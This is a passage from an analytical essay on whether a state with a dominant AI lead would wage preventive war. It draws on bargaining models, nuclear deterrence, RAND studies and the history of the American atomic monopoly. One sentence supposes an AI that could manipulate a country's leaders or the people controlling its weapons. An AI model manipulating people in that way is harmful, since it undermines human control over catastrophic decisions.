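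War now is worth 1.8 − *k* to the holder. Under peace, the rival could fight next period for an expected 0.5 − *k*, so the holder must leave it that much then and can keep 0.5 + *k*. This period, the holder can take the whole prize, because the rival would get only 0.2 − *k* by fighting now and does better by waiting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.5 + *k* to the holder, as long as *k* is no more than 0.5. The holder attacks if 1.8 − *k* is greater than 1.5 + *k*, which means *k* is below 0.15.

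Now compare a cheap war, with *k* at 0.1, and a war that brings nuclear retaliation, with *k* at 0.9. The holder's payoff comes first:

| | War now | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.1 | 1.7, 0.1 | 1.6, 0.4 |
| *k* = 0.9 | 0.9, −0.7 | 2, 0 |

When war would do it little damage, the holder attacks. When war would bring nuclear retaliation, the holder would lose more than half of what it could have in peace, so it does not attack. In the bottom row, the rival also finds war so terrible that it concedes everything. This result assumes that the holder makes every offer, but a real nuclear-armed rival could make its own demands.

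The low-damage war leaves the two sides a total of 1.8, while peace would leave 2. Suppose the rival promised to let the holder keep 0.8 of the next prize. The holder would end up with 1.8 and the rival with 0.2, so both would do better than if they fought. But the rival will be able to get 0.4 next period by threatening war, and the holder knows this.

Two of the other options could remove the holder's reason to attack. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to limit or give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack, and that European powers once expected states that gained territory to allow others compensating gains. If the rival accepted verifiable limits on its AI programme that kept the holder's chance of victory above 0.6, the holder would no longer gain by attacking, even with *k* at 0.1. Sabotage could have the same effect without the rival's consent. If it costs the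 holder 0.05 and keeps its chance of victory at 0.7, the holder gets 1.75, which is better than war or waiting. This calculation leaves out retaliation, but it suggests that even a very careful government might be tempted to sabotage its rival.

The threshold of 0.15 depends on assumptions the analyst has to supply. If the rival makes the offers, the holder keeps less of the later prize and attacks whenever *k* is below 0.8. Nuclear retaliation at 0.9 still narrowly prevents war. The length of the future matters even more. If the next period stands for several decades and its prize is worth 10, the holder attacks whenever *k* is below 1.95, even if it makes the offers, and retaliation at 0.9 no longer deters it. Fearon also measures the costs of war relative to what the states could gain by winning. A government that expects AI to settle the entire future will therefore give less weight to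 the same amount of destruction.

The threshold also doesn't predict whether a particular crisis will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis ends in war and another doesn't is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The example can show when war becomes tempting to a rational holder, but that holder might still keep the peace.

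### Whether nuclear retaliation would still deter

The value of *k* would depend on whether a rival could still retaliate. Fearon takes up this question in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), using "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He argues that AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence only if it made possible either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence, and he thinks neither is likely.

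A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at nearly the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them together. Better sensors and analysis would help the attacker, but the defender can respond with decoys. Fearon also cites work by Edward Geist suggesting that no computer may be able to combine the sensor data well enough. A cyberattack on the defender's command system would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The defender can also isolate its launch systems more rigorously and encrypt its orders with printed tables of random codes.

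Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve, because a state can deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile. Smugglers move huge quantities of drugs across guarded borders, and a government that feared for its deterrent could move small nuclear devices the same way. If AI made the oceans transparent, the government could keep its missile submarines in a large inland lake. Russia's Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defences, and work on it began long before any AI could threaten Russia's forces.

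If Fearon is right, a holder can't safely invade a nuclear-armed state, however large the holder's economy or drone fleet. Fearon's chapter compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. It compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the sides bid by accepting risk and the one that cares more may win. North Korea has 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, but the American advantage in everything else has not made it give up its nuclear weapons. A holder could therefore coerce such a state only on lesser matters, but states without nuclear weapons lack this protection. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects that the first armies to use AI well may make similar territorial gains.

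Others, including Hendrycks et al. and Pimpale, think AI might make a disarming strike possible. The main weakness in Fearon's case is that his countermeasures take time. A rival has to realise its deterrent is in danger before it can build decoys or move its submarines, and a government with a sudden lead might strike before then. Fearon accepts that AI could make a strike more likely to succeed against forces that didn't adapt, and that fear of such a strike could be dangerous in a crisis. He also admits he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders or the people who control its weapons.

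Even so, Fearon seems to have the better argument where the holder is careful. Suppose that each side loses nothing if a disarming strike works and 0.9 if it fails. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the holder attacks if it thinks the strike has more than about an 83 per cent chance of working. Such a government would accept nearly a one-in-six chance of nuclear retaliation, so 0.9 is surely too small a loss for leaders who weigh catastrophe soundly. If they put the loss of their cities at 10, they would attack only if the strike were more than 98.5 per cent likely to work. Nobody could establish a figure like that for an operation that no state has ever tried. Patell and Guest apply a similar test. In their view, a holder has a decisive strategic advantage only if it can bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. A government that wrongly trusted its own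 estimate might still attack, but it would no longer fit the premise that leaders know what they have.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states would go to war to secure AGI for themselves or deny it to others in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The framework has four variables: the characteristics of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and how strongly leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable (RAND version, quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). Conflict here includes both war and excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger.

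The first three correspond roughly to parts of the two-period example. The shift is the fall in the holder's chance of victory from 0.9 to 0.5, the effectiveness of an attack is its chance of winning now, and the cost is *k*. The fourth can reverse the result. If the holder is certain that war will come next period anyway, waiting is worth 1.5 − *k*, and fighting now is worth 0.3 more whatever *k* is. Even with *k* at 0.9, the holder would choose a nuclear war this year over one next year. That choice follows correctly from the belief that war is inevitable, so the danger comes entirely from that belief.

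Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This runs against much of the discussion of MAIM, which focuses on rivals attacking the leader.

The RAND version reaches the same conclusions as the working paper, but compares "preventive attacks" rather than preventive wars. A state could bomb one data centre or disable its power supply without starting a war, so limited attacks might be fairly likely even if war is not. The low probability in both versions is for war, so it is less reassuring about smaller attacks. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the possible means. He notes that the victim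 might not be able to prove who was responsible, which makes a threat of retaliation less convincing.

In the passages that Clark quotes, the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first mover. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, since a state that falls behind has time to catch up. Mueller assumes that widespread adoption will take more than a few years after AGI arrives. The RAND analysis recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, because an attacker gains little by destroying one site among many.

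The two-period example suggests why a monopolist might be the more likely attacker. Before the holder pulls ahead, its rival has an even chance of winning a war now and a 10 per cent chance next period, so attacking now is worth 1 − *k*. The future holder can offer the rival up to all of this period's prize, worth 1, so a peaceful deal is possible however small *k* is. A holder with a shrinking lead is harder to satisfy with a deal, because war is worth up to 1.8 to it and this period's prize is still worth only 1. If the next prize is worth 10, however, the rival also attacks for any *k* below 1.75. The difference between the two nearly disappears if both expect the first state to gain AGI to keep its advantage for a very long time.

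*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that both, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of the range of estimates and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Much of this disagreement is about the technology. Powell's condition supports the pessimists if AI is likely to shift power suddenly and permanently, but it supports Burdette and Demelash if the shift is gradual and nuclear retaliation remains possible. Mueller adds that China's leaders might not want to attack American laboratories at all, since they could let the United States do the pioneering work and expect to apply the results better. They would then have more reason to spy on the laboratories than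 to sabotage them.

### The case for holding back

Growth is an attractive option for a government that decides against war, because AI that raises output benefits the holder whether or not any rival gives way. Growth can also make war more tempting, since there will be more to win. Its effect on the choice between war and peace depends on whether it would continue during a war. Suppose that peaceful use of AI doubles the next prize in the example to 2, and that a war now would prevent this. War is still worth 1.8 − *k*, but peace is now worth 2 + *k*, so the holder keeps the peace even if *k* is close to zero. If growth continued during a war, war would be worth 2.7 − *k*, and the holder would attack whenever *k* was below 0.35.

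The first case is closer to the present situation, because the leading country can't make advanced AI alone. Miles Brundage, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands are important to producing most of the world's advanced computing power for AI. A holder that started a war in East Asia could lose much of that supply in the first weeks. Its allies would also have to consider whether the same weapon might one day threaten them. A calculating holder therefore has reason to share some of the benefits with the states it depends on, and to reassure them before they look for protection elsewhere. Self-interest of this kind is a more reliable motive than generosity, though it would weaken if AI allowed the holder to make everything at home.

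Legitimacy also lowers costs, because the holder spends less on inspecting, policing and occupying other countries when their governments regard an arrangement as tolerable. A government that conquers a large country also has to govern it. An analyst should include these costs in *k*, which can easily be large even when the fighting is cheap.

For similar reasons, Patell and Guest reject the objection that restraint is a favour to adversaries. They argue that restraint benefits the holder, because a preventive war against a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the holder won. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) offer compatible advice to the United States, which is not yet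 a holder. They recommend that it put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race and keep as many long-term choices open as possible. Keeping choices open also makes sense for a holder, because it can wait and still attack next year, but it can't undo a war.

Powell describes how waiting can be expensive even if no one breaks a promise, because a state that lives beside a threat has to pay for deterrence every year. If deterrence over many years would cost more than the expected cost of a war to remove the threat, a rational government may prefer the war. Automated defences might make deterrence cheap, but a race to match every new weapon would make it expensive. The government with the AI advantage would then have a reason to attack even if its lead wasn't shrinking.

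A government that is restrained in this sense can still bargain very hard. In the example, the holder keeps the peace and still takes the whole of the first prize, because the rival has no better option than to accept. A careful government with a dominant capability would probably avoid war with nuclear powers, damage their AI programmes if it could do so quietly, press weaker states for trade terms, bases or votes, and present all this as moderation. Other states could tolerate this, but they would have good reason to keep trying to catch up.

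## What governments did with earlier dominant weapons

The American atomic monopoly is one fairly close historical test of how a government with a dominant weapon behaves. From the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. The Soviet Union was hostile and working hard to catch up, and the American lead had to end eventually. This gave the United States a reason to launch a preventive attack, but it never did. Historians disagree about why, which matters here because only some of the possible reasons would also restrain a government with a dominant AI capability.

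### How many bombs there were, and who knew

The arsenal was very small at first. The official count comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives a higher series:

| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 |
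| Gartner | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 | 369 |

Part of the difference may come from the dates of the counts, since the stockpile was growing so fast that a summer count would be well below a December one. In both series, the United States had a few dozen bombs at most for the first half of its monopoly. Even these figures overstate how many bombs it had ready to use. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had just taken over the weapons, probably had parts for seven bombs and had not fully assembled any. Air force planners had asked in September 1945 for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466.

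Few people knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. In December 1945 the Evening Post's *500 Atomic Bombs a Year* (1945) reported the chemist Irving Langmuir's claim that the country was spending $500 million a year on bombs that cost $1 million each. When members of Congress asked about the stockpile in early 1948, David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told them that the supply was "adequate" without giving exact figures, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Bombs* (1948). Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law that created the commission, complained in a 1949 speech that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others could say whether the country had five bombs or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). The Energy Department did not release its figures for the early Cold War until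 1993 (Norris, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, 2013).

### What the United States did with its lead

The United States' first major initiative was to offer to give up its atomic monopoly. In early 1946, a group led by Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. Under the plan, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, no nation would own atomic weapons, stockpiles of bomb material or the plants that could make them. The authority would spread its plants among countries to keep a strategic balance. If a government seized the plants on its soil, it would reveal its warlike intentions, and the others would have time to respond.

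Bernard Baruch took a tougher version to the United Nations that June, adding a rule that no great power could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and stop its own programme. The Soviet government wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first. This was a commitment problem, because each side had to trust a promise that the other could later break. The plan would have ended the American monopoly if it had worked, so it is evidence against the idea that a holder always clings to its advantage. But it would have kept the United States ahead throughout the transition, which was the part Stalin had most reason to fear.

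The United States got more from its allies than from the Soviet Union. In 1947 and early 1948 its nuclear diplomacy focused more directly on Britain than on the Soviets, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. A wartime agreement had given Britain a say in any use of the bomb. But Britain badly needed American economic help, and in January 1948 it gave up that right and accepted a smaller share of the available uranium, without anyone having to mention the bomb as a threat.

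In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin, although only the United States had atomic weapons. President Harry Truman kept American forces in the city and supplied it by air, without threatening an atomic attack. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain. This was the type that had bombed Hiroshima, but the aircraft he sent could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American atomic monopoly evidently didn't stop him from starting the crisis, but it may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes.

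During the crisis the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman to transfer the bombs to the armed forces. Truman refused, and Forrestal wrote in his diary that the president didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Civilians kept custody until 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower began to transfer operational weapons to the military.

In September 1948 the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons and to plan accordingly. NSC-30 reserved the decision to use them for the president and deliberately did not specify when or for what purpose he should do so. The historian David Holloway observes that an atomic air offensive became the central element of American strategy for a war with the Soviet Union. So three years after Hiroshima, the United States had a war plan built around the bomb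 but no policy on when using it would be justified. This left Truman free to be cautious, but it would also have allowed another president to be reckless.

### The advocates of preventive war

Many officers wanted to use the lead before it disappeared. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces their argument to air power theory, which held that no defence could stop every bomber, so the safest course was to destroy an enemy's bombers and factories before they could be used. Some officers concluded that attacking first was a form of defence. General Orvil Anderson wrote in an official report on the bombing of Japan that an enemy who builds a force intended to destroy America has already committed an act of war. Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war with nuclear weapons in a classified memorandum.

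The idea of striking first reached the president through official channels. After the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, an evaluation board chaired by the physicist Karl Compton recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that Truman should consider this. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs in the report they sent him and acknowledged that the decision was political and his to make. In his covering letter, Forrestal called the proposed strike "retaliation", although it was meant to prevent an attack.

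The boldest public calls for preventive war came in August 1950, a year after the American nuclear monopoly ended. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson, the head of the Air War College, then recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff removed him from his post. The government had already rejected the idea in NSC-68, a strategy review that Paul Nitze's staff at the State Department completed in April. NSC-68 judged that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that the war would do moral damage at home even if they supported it. But it allowed for striking first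 if a Soviet attack was clearly about to begin.

Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against reading the whole period through that remark, because he thinks Truman was applying a later idea of deterrence to years when the military planned chiefly to win a war by destroying Soviet industry. The warning is fair about the planners, but Truman had the bracketed paragraphs in front of him and didn't adopt them, so his later account of his views is at least consistent with what he did.

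After losing its nuclear monopoly, the US government chose to stay ahead of the Soviet Union by expanding its arsenal. Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, covers the decision at length. The US stockpile passed 1,000 warheads in 1953 and 22,000 in 1961. Norris argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched each new technical advance, so the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it.

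### Why the United States did not attack

The simplest explanation is that bombs were scarce. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon reported to the Joint Chiefs on a plan to attack seventy Soviet cities. The attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but Gentile reports that the committee expected it to have little effect on the public's will to fight and thought it might even unite the people behind their government. Holloway adds that the chiefs included in their next emergency war plan the conclusion that the attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. By the official count, the United States had only 50 bombs in 1948, fewer than one for each city. This explanation fits the rational-actor model very well. It also supports the premise that leaders know what they have, at least for the few who had seen the figures.

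An attack in 1947 would have failed because the United States had too few bombs, but that shortage was partly a choice. The government made seven bombs in 1946 and four in 1947, then 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949. Better designs, which the commission tested in the spring of 1948, explain part of the increase. Still, a government determined to exploit its monopoly would surely have made production a higher priority in 1946.

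Fear for Europe made attacking the Soviet Union look even worse. American planners believed that Soviet armies could easily overrun much of Western Europe, and their early plans assumed that Allied forces would withdraw. By 1948 they hoped to retreat fighting and hold the Rhine. The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate for an atomic attack by invading Western Europe, even without atomic weapons of its own. Of all the explanations, this one best supports the premise that leaders weigh catastrophe soundly, including catastrophe that falls on other countries. It also shows that a rival may be able to retaliate by quite different means from the ones in which the holder leads.

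The evidence for moral aversion is mixed. Truman disliked the bomb and kept it away from the military, and NSC-68 gave moral as well as practical reasons against preventive war. Gentile finds that even officers who favoured preventive war were often cryptic about it because it offended the American ideal of never striking first. But the same government approved war plans that would have killed enormous numbers of civilians in cities, and Broiler, the plan of November 1947, treated civilian suffering as a bonus. The aversion seems to have applied much more to starting a war than to how the United States would fight one. This is encouraging but limited evidence for the premise of stable aims. American leaders kept their old rule against striking first when they gained a new weapon, but nobody can say whether they would have kept it if victory had been easy and certain.

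Domestic politics also worked against war. Americans wanted their soldiers home, and Congress cut the defence budget. According to American Foreign Relations, Truman won approval in 1946 for little more than the new Strategic Air Command and the Bikini tests. Anderson lost his post partly because his remarks frightened the public. This explanation counts against the premise that the state acts as a single decision-maker. It suggests that the country held back because its institutions wanted different things, and that a more united government might have been more dangerous.

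For most of its atomic monopoly, the US government hadn't worked out what an attack would achieve. The military at first treated the atomic bomb as a more powerful version of the bombs it already had, and its first plan for war with the Soviet Union chose much the same kinds of targets it had bombed in Germany and Japan. NSC-30 came three years into the monopoly, and the Harmon committee finished its work three months before the Soviet test. This slow planning undermines the premise that leaders understand the capability they have, even though the eventual answer favoured restraint. The premise that the military obeys held up better. The military argued for changes in policy, but no commander tried to force one.

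The last explanation is that leaders saw no need to hurry because they expected the monopoly to last. Publicly, Truman had said since 1945 that other countries would catch up in time. His statement announcing the Soviet test quoted his earlier words and recalled a joint declaration with Britain and Canada that no nation could in fact have a monopoly (Truman, 1949). Privately, most officials had not thought a Soviet test possible until years later, according to *President Truman announces Soviets have exploded a nuclear device* (2009), and in July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still considered 1953 the most likely date. A calculating government can reasonably wait if it expects to stay ahead for several more years, so on this account American restraint resulted partly from a mistaken forecast.

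If American leaders had held back mainly because they mistakenly expected a long monopoly, the Soviet test of 1949 should have led to an attack, or at least a serious plan for one. The United States still had hundreds of bombs to the Soviet Union's few, and could see its advantage disappearing. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that support for preventive war within the government between 1949 and 1954 was much wider than earlier accounts suggested, and that worry about the shifting balance affected policy. Powell's model predicts this reaction. Yet NSC-68 rejected preventive war, and Eisenhower's government, which was far better armed, rejected it again in 1954. The expectation of a long monopoly can help explain the calm before 1949, but something else restrained leaders afterwards.

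George Quester wrote a book about the unused American nuclear monopoly because the temptation to exploit it looks so strong in theory. John Lewis Gaddis explained American restraint up to 1958 as a kind of self-deterrence, in which practical limits, worried allies and moral doubts all played a part. For the monopoly years, the war plans and the Harmon report favour the practical reasons, which were that the United States had too few bombs and that Europe was at risk. Moral and political objections became more important later, as the arsenal grew and the practical reasons weakened. We can't tell from the documents whether any of these reasons would have been enough alone. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, calls this kind of work writing the history of something that never happened, and notes that good historians are wary of drawing general lessons from it. The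 United States behaved much as a careful government would have, but it came to do so with poor information and only after years without a clear policy.

### Stopping others from catching up

Governments have more often considered a limited attack on a rival's weapons programme than an all-out war. In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy and his senior advisers considered bombing China's nuclear facilities or sending covert paramilitary teams to destroy them. American officials also discussed the possibility with senior figures from Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive (2001), which summarises work by two of its analysts. Their article *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) is the most detailed account of the episode. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to explore whether the Soviet Union would join in or accept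 some kind of action. Historians dispute whether he meant a military attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wasn't interested.

Meanwhile a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would change little, because the United States would keep an enormous military advantage and China would go on supporting small border conflicts and revolutionary wars. The department advised keeping existing policies. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received the study favourably, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). The article's title overstates the study's influence, since Khrushchev's refusal and Kennedy's death also made an attack less likely. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. China tested one the next month. Its uranium core surprised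 American analysts who had expected plutonium, so a strike on the facilities they knew about might well have failed to end the programme.

Five years later the Soviet Union considered the same target. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, and similar hints appeared in the press. China's leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that October, and they agreed to talks about the border. No attack followed. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb but had few ways to deliver one to Soviet cities, so even a small and vulnerable arsenal may have made Moscow hesitate. The hints might also have been a bluff, and if so, they were fairly effective in pressuring China.

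The best systematic evidence is Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), which covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states have targeted facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Examples include the Allied raids on the heavy-water plant in Norway during the Second World War and Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

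A state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when it felt highly threatened. Fuhrmann and Kreps measured threat by a history of violent conflict between the two states, a very autocratic government in the target, and opposed foreign policies. Fear of military retaliation or international condemnation didn't seem to deter attackers, who they wrote would accept serious consequences if the threat was great enough. Other researchers later re-ran the original code on the original data and got the same estimate for violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether other cases or variables would give the same result.

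The finding about retaliation is evidence against the view that leaders weigh costs cautiously, but most of the targets had no nuclear weapons. Risking Iraqi missiles or a lost trade agreement is different from risking the destruction of one's own cities. The obvious exception was China, which had nuclear weapons by 1969, and the Soviet Union did not attack its nuclear program.

Iran fits the pattern closely. It had no nuclear weapons and a long history of violence with Israel, and both Israel and the United States regarded its autocratic government as an enemy. Israel began bombing its nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists on 13 June 2025, and American bombers struck three sites nine days later. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, as the attackers must have expected. American agencies' early estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear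 programme ranged from months to years, and international inspectors couldn't confirm where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. The attackers were therefore willing to act without being sure the attack would work, and they didn't know afterwards how well it had.

The 1964 and 1969 cases are better guides than Iran to an AI race between the United States and China, because both countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless, and doubt that cyberattacks or other means could reliably eliminate a rival's programme. But they think leaders might accept a risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. A smaller country with an ambitious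 AI project and no nuclear deterrent would have more reason to fear an attack.

### American dominance after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States with far stronger conventional forces than any other country. This dominance was weaker than the atomic monopoly in that Russia and China had nuclear weapons, but stronger in that it lasted much longer and the United States could use it repeatedly.

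American governments used it mainly against countries that couldn't hit back very hard. They fought Iraq in 1991, Serbia in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001, Iraq again in 2003 and Libya in 2011, but did not attack Russia or China. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared to bomb North Korea's main nuclear site but negotiated instead. North Korea had thousands of conventional artillery pieces within range of Seoul, which protected it in much the same way as Soviet armies near Western Europe had protected Moscow in the 1940s. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The American decisions are roughly those the calculating government of the previous section would make.

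The 2003 war is harder to reconcile with careful leadership. Kennedy had promised in 1963 that the United States would "never start a war", and President Ronald Reagan promised much the same in 1983. Bacevich's *Tailors to the Emperor* contrasts these statements with the doctrine of preventive war that George W. Bush's administration announced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The administration called its policy pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who is about to attack. The strategist Colin Gray criticised officials for confusing the two, since few people object to pre-emption and the dispute was about prevention. The United States was dominant and had excellent intelligence services, yet it invaded Iraq to remove chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes that turned out not to exist in anything like the form the administration had described.

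The same dominant state also let its most important rival grow. A leaked Pentagon draft in 1992 said American strategy should prevent a new competitor from emerging, but officials softened the language after public criticism. The United States then supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, partly because it expected trade to change China. *Making Grand Strategy* (Trachtenberg, 1999) noted that many observers could see no coherent long-term policy in Washington's conduct since 1991. That fits poorly with the premise that a government is a single actor with stable aims. But the inconsistency wasn't obviously bad, since a government that had consistently followed the 1992 draft might have fought China decades ago.

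More recently, American policy has moved back towards nuclear superiority. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes the current administration's new weapons, missile defences and retreat from arms control as consistent with a bid for escalation dominance, the ability to prevail at every level of a conflict. It also argues that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed such dominance was achievable or safe. If that is right, presidents became cautious when the danger was immediate, but their governments otherwise kept pursuing superiority. A government with a dominant AI capability might take many irreversible steps without ever facing a crisis as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis.

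### How far the nuclear analogy goes

This evidence is limited because only one country has ever had a nuclear monopoly, under one president, while memories of a world war were still fresh. Even that case remains poorly understood. *Rethinking the Bomb*, an article on American grand strategy, concedes that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain American leaders' important choices about nuclear weapons.

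Survivorship bias also makes the later record of nuclear crises look somewhat safer than it was, because people can study the Cold War only if it didn't destroy them. This matters much less for the years before 1949, when the United States could have bombed the Soviet Union and historians would still have survived to study it. People also classify wars in a biased way. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, suggests that scholars have judged preventive wars to be rare partly because they dislike crediting dictators with genuine fear or admitting that democracies plan to attack. Democracies and their allies have at least considered preventive war. The British talked of destroying rival fleets in port, and the Poles and French discussed attacking Hitler early. A history of wars that counts only declared motives will therefore make holders of dominant weapons look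 more restrained than they were.

Unlike an atomic bomb, AI also has civilian uses. Truman could restrain himself by leaving the bombs in storage under civilian guard. A government that locked away its best AI would lose much of the economic benefit, but if it kept the system in civilian use, it would be tempted to use it for diplomacy, spying and military planning too. The line between having the capability and using it would be much less clear. AI's civilian uses do make it safer in one way, because a rival can't easily treat every data centre as a weapon, and bombing one would also damage an economy the attacker may depend on.

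Ownership differs just as much. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government control of the bomb, its materials and the research behind it, whereas private companies build advanced AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He puts the budget of CAISI, the government's testing body, at only $10 million, less than the pay of a senior AI researcher at a top laboratory. An order that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 asked some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Truman and Forrestal argued about which part of the government should hold the bomb, but a president today might first have to get control of the AI from the company that built it.

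The comparison is less reassuring because governments might act faster with AI. The Truman administration took three years to produce NSC-30 and almost four to estimate what an atomic offensive would achieve, and that delay helped keep the peace. The current American lead in AI is perhaps six to nine months. A government that moved as slowly as Truman's would lose such a lead before deciding how to use it, which might be the best outcome. But a sudden, larger lead could push officials to act before they had studied the consequences, especially if AI systems did the staff work that once took years.

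AI capability is also harder to measure than a stock of bombs. The number of bombs was secret, but the few people who knew it could compare it with a list of seventy cities. Rendall and colleagues point out that planes and missiles can be counted, while AI capabilities can only be assessed, and that the assessments are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it was ahead, and each might then enter a war expecting to win.

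Finally, the best-documented reason for American restraint, a shortage of bombs, may not apply to AI. Each bomb needed scarce material and months of industrial work, but once a company has trained an AI model, it can copy the model at little cost and run as many copies as its computers allow. Although a military campaign would still need aircraft, missiles and soldiers, a holder wouldn't have to wait four years between building its first working system and using it on a large scale. Truman's other practical reason for restraint, the rival's ability to do terrible damage in return, is more likely to apply.

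## Whether leaders would judge the advantage correctly

A rival's ability to retaliate restrains a holder only if the holder's leaders know about it and take it seriously. Leaders who wrongly believe they have a decisive advantage could attack or threaten a rival they can't disarm. Other leaders could miss a real advantage, for example if their country's companies built a decisive system and officials took it for another useful product. Rivals can misjudge the holder in the same ways, by ignoring a project that threatens them or attacking one that doesn't.

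### Why AI makes both mistakes likely

AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile arsenals, partly because progress happens in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Outsiders can't easily assess these, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out in her and her colleagues' collection on the AGI race. Since companies do much of this work, a president may know little more about the country's best system than its owner chooses to explain.

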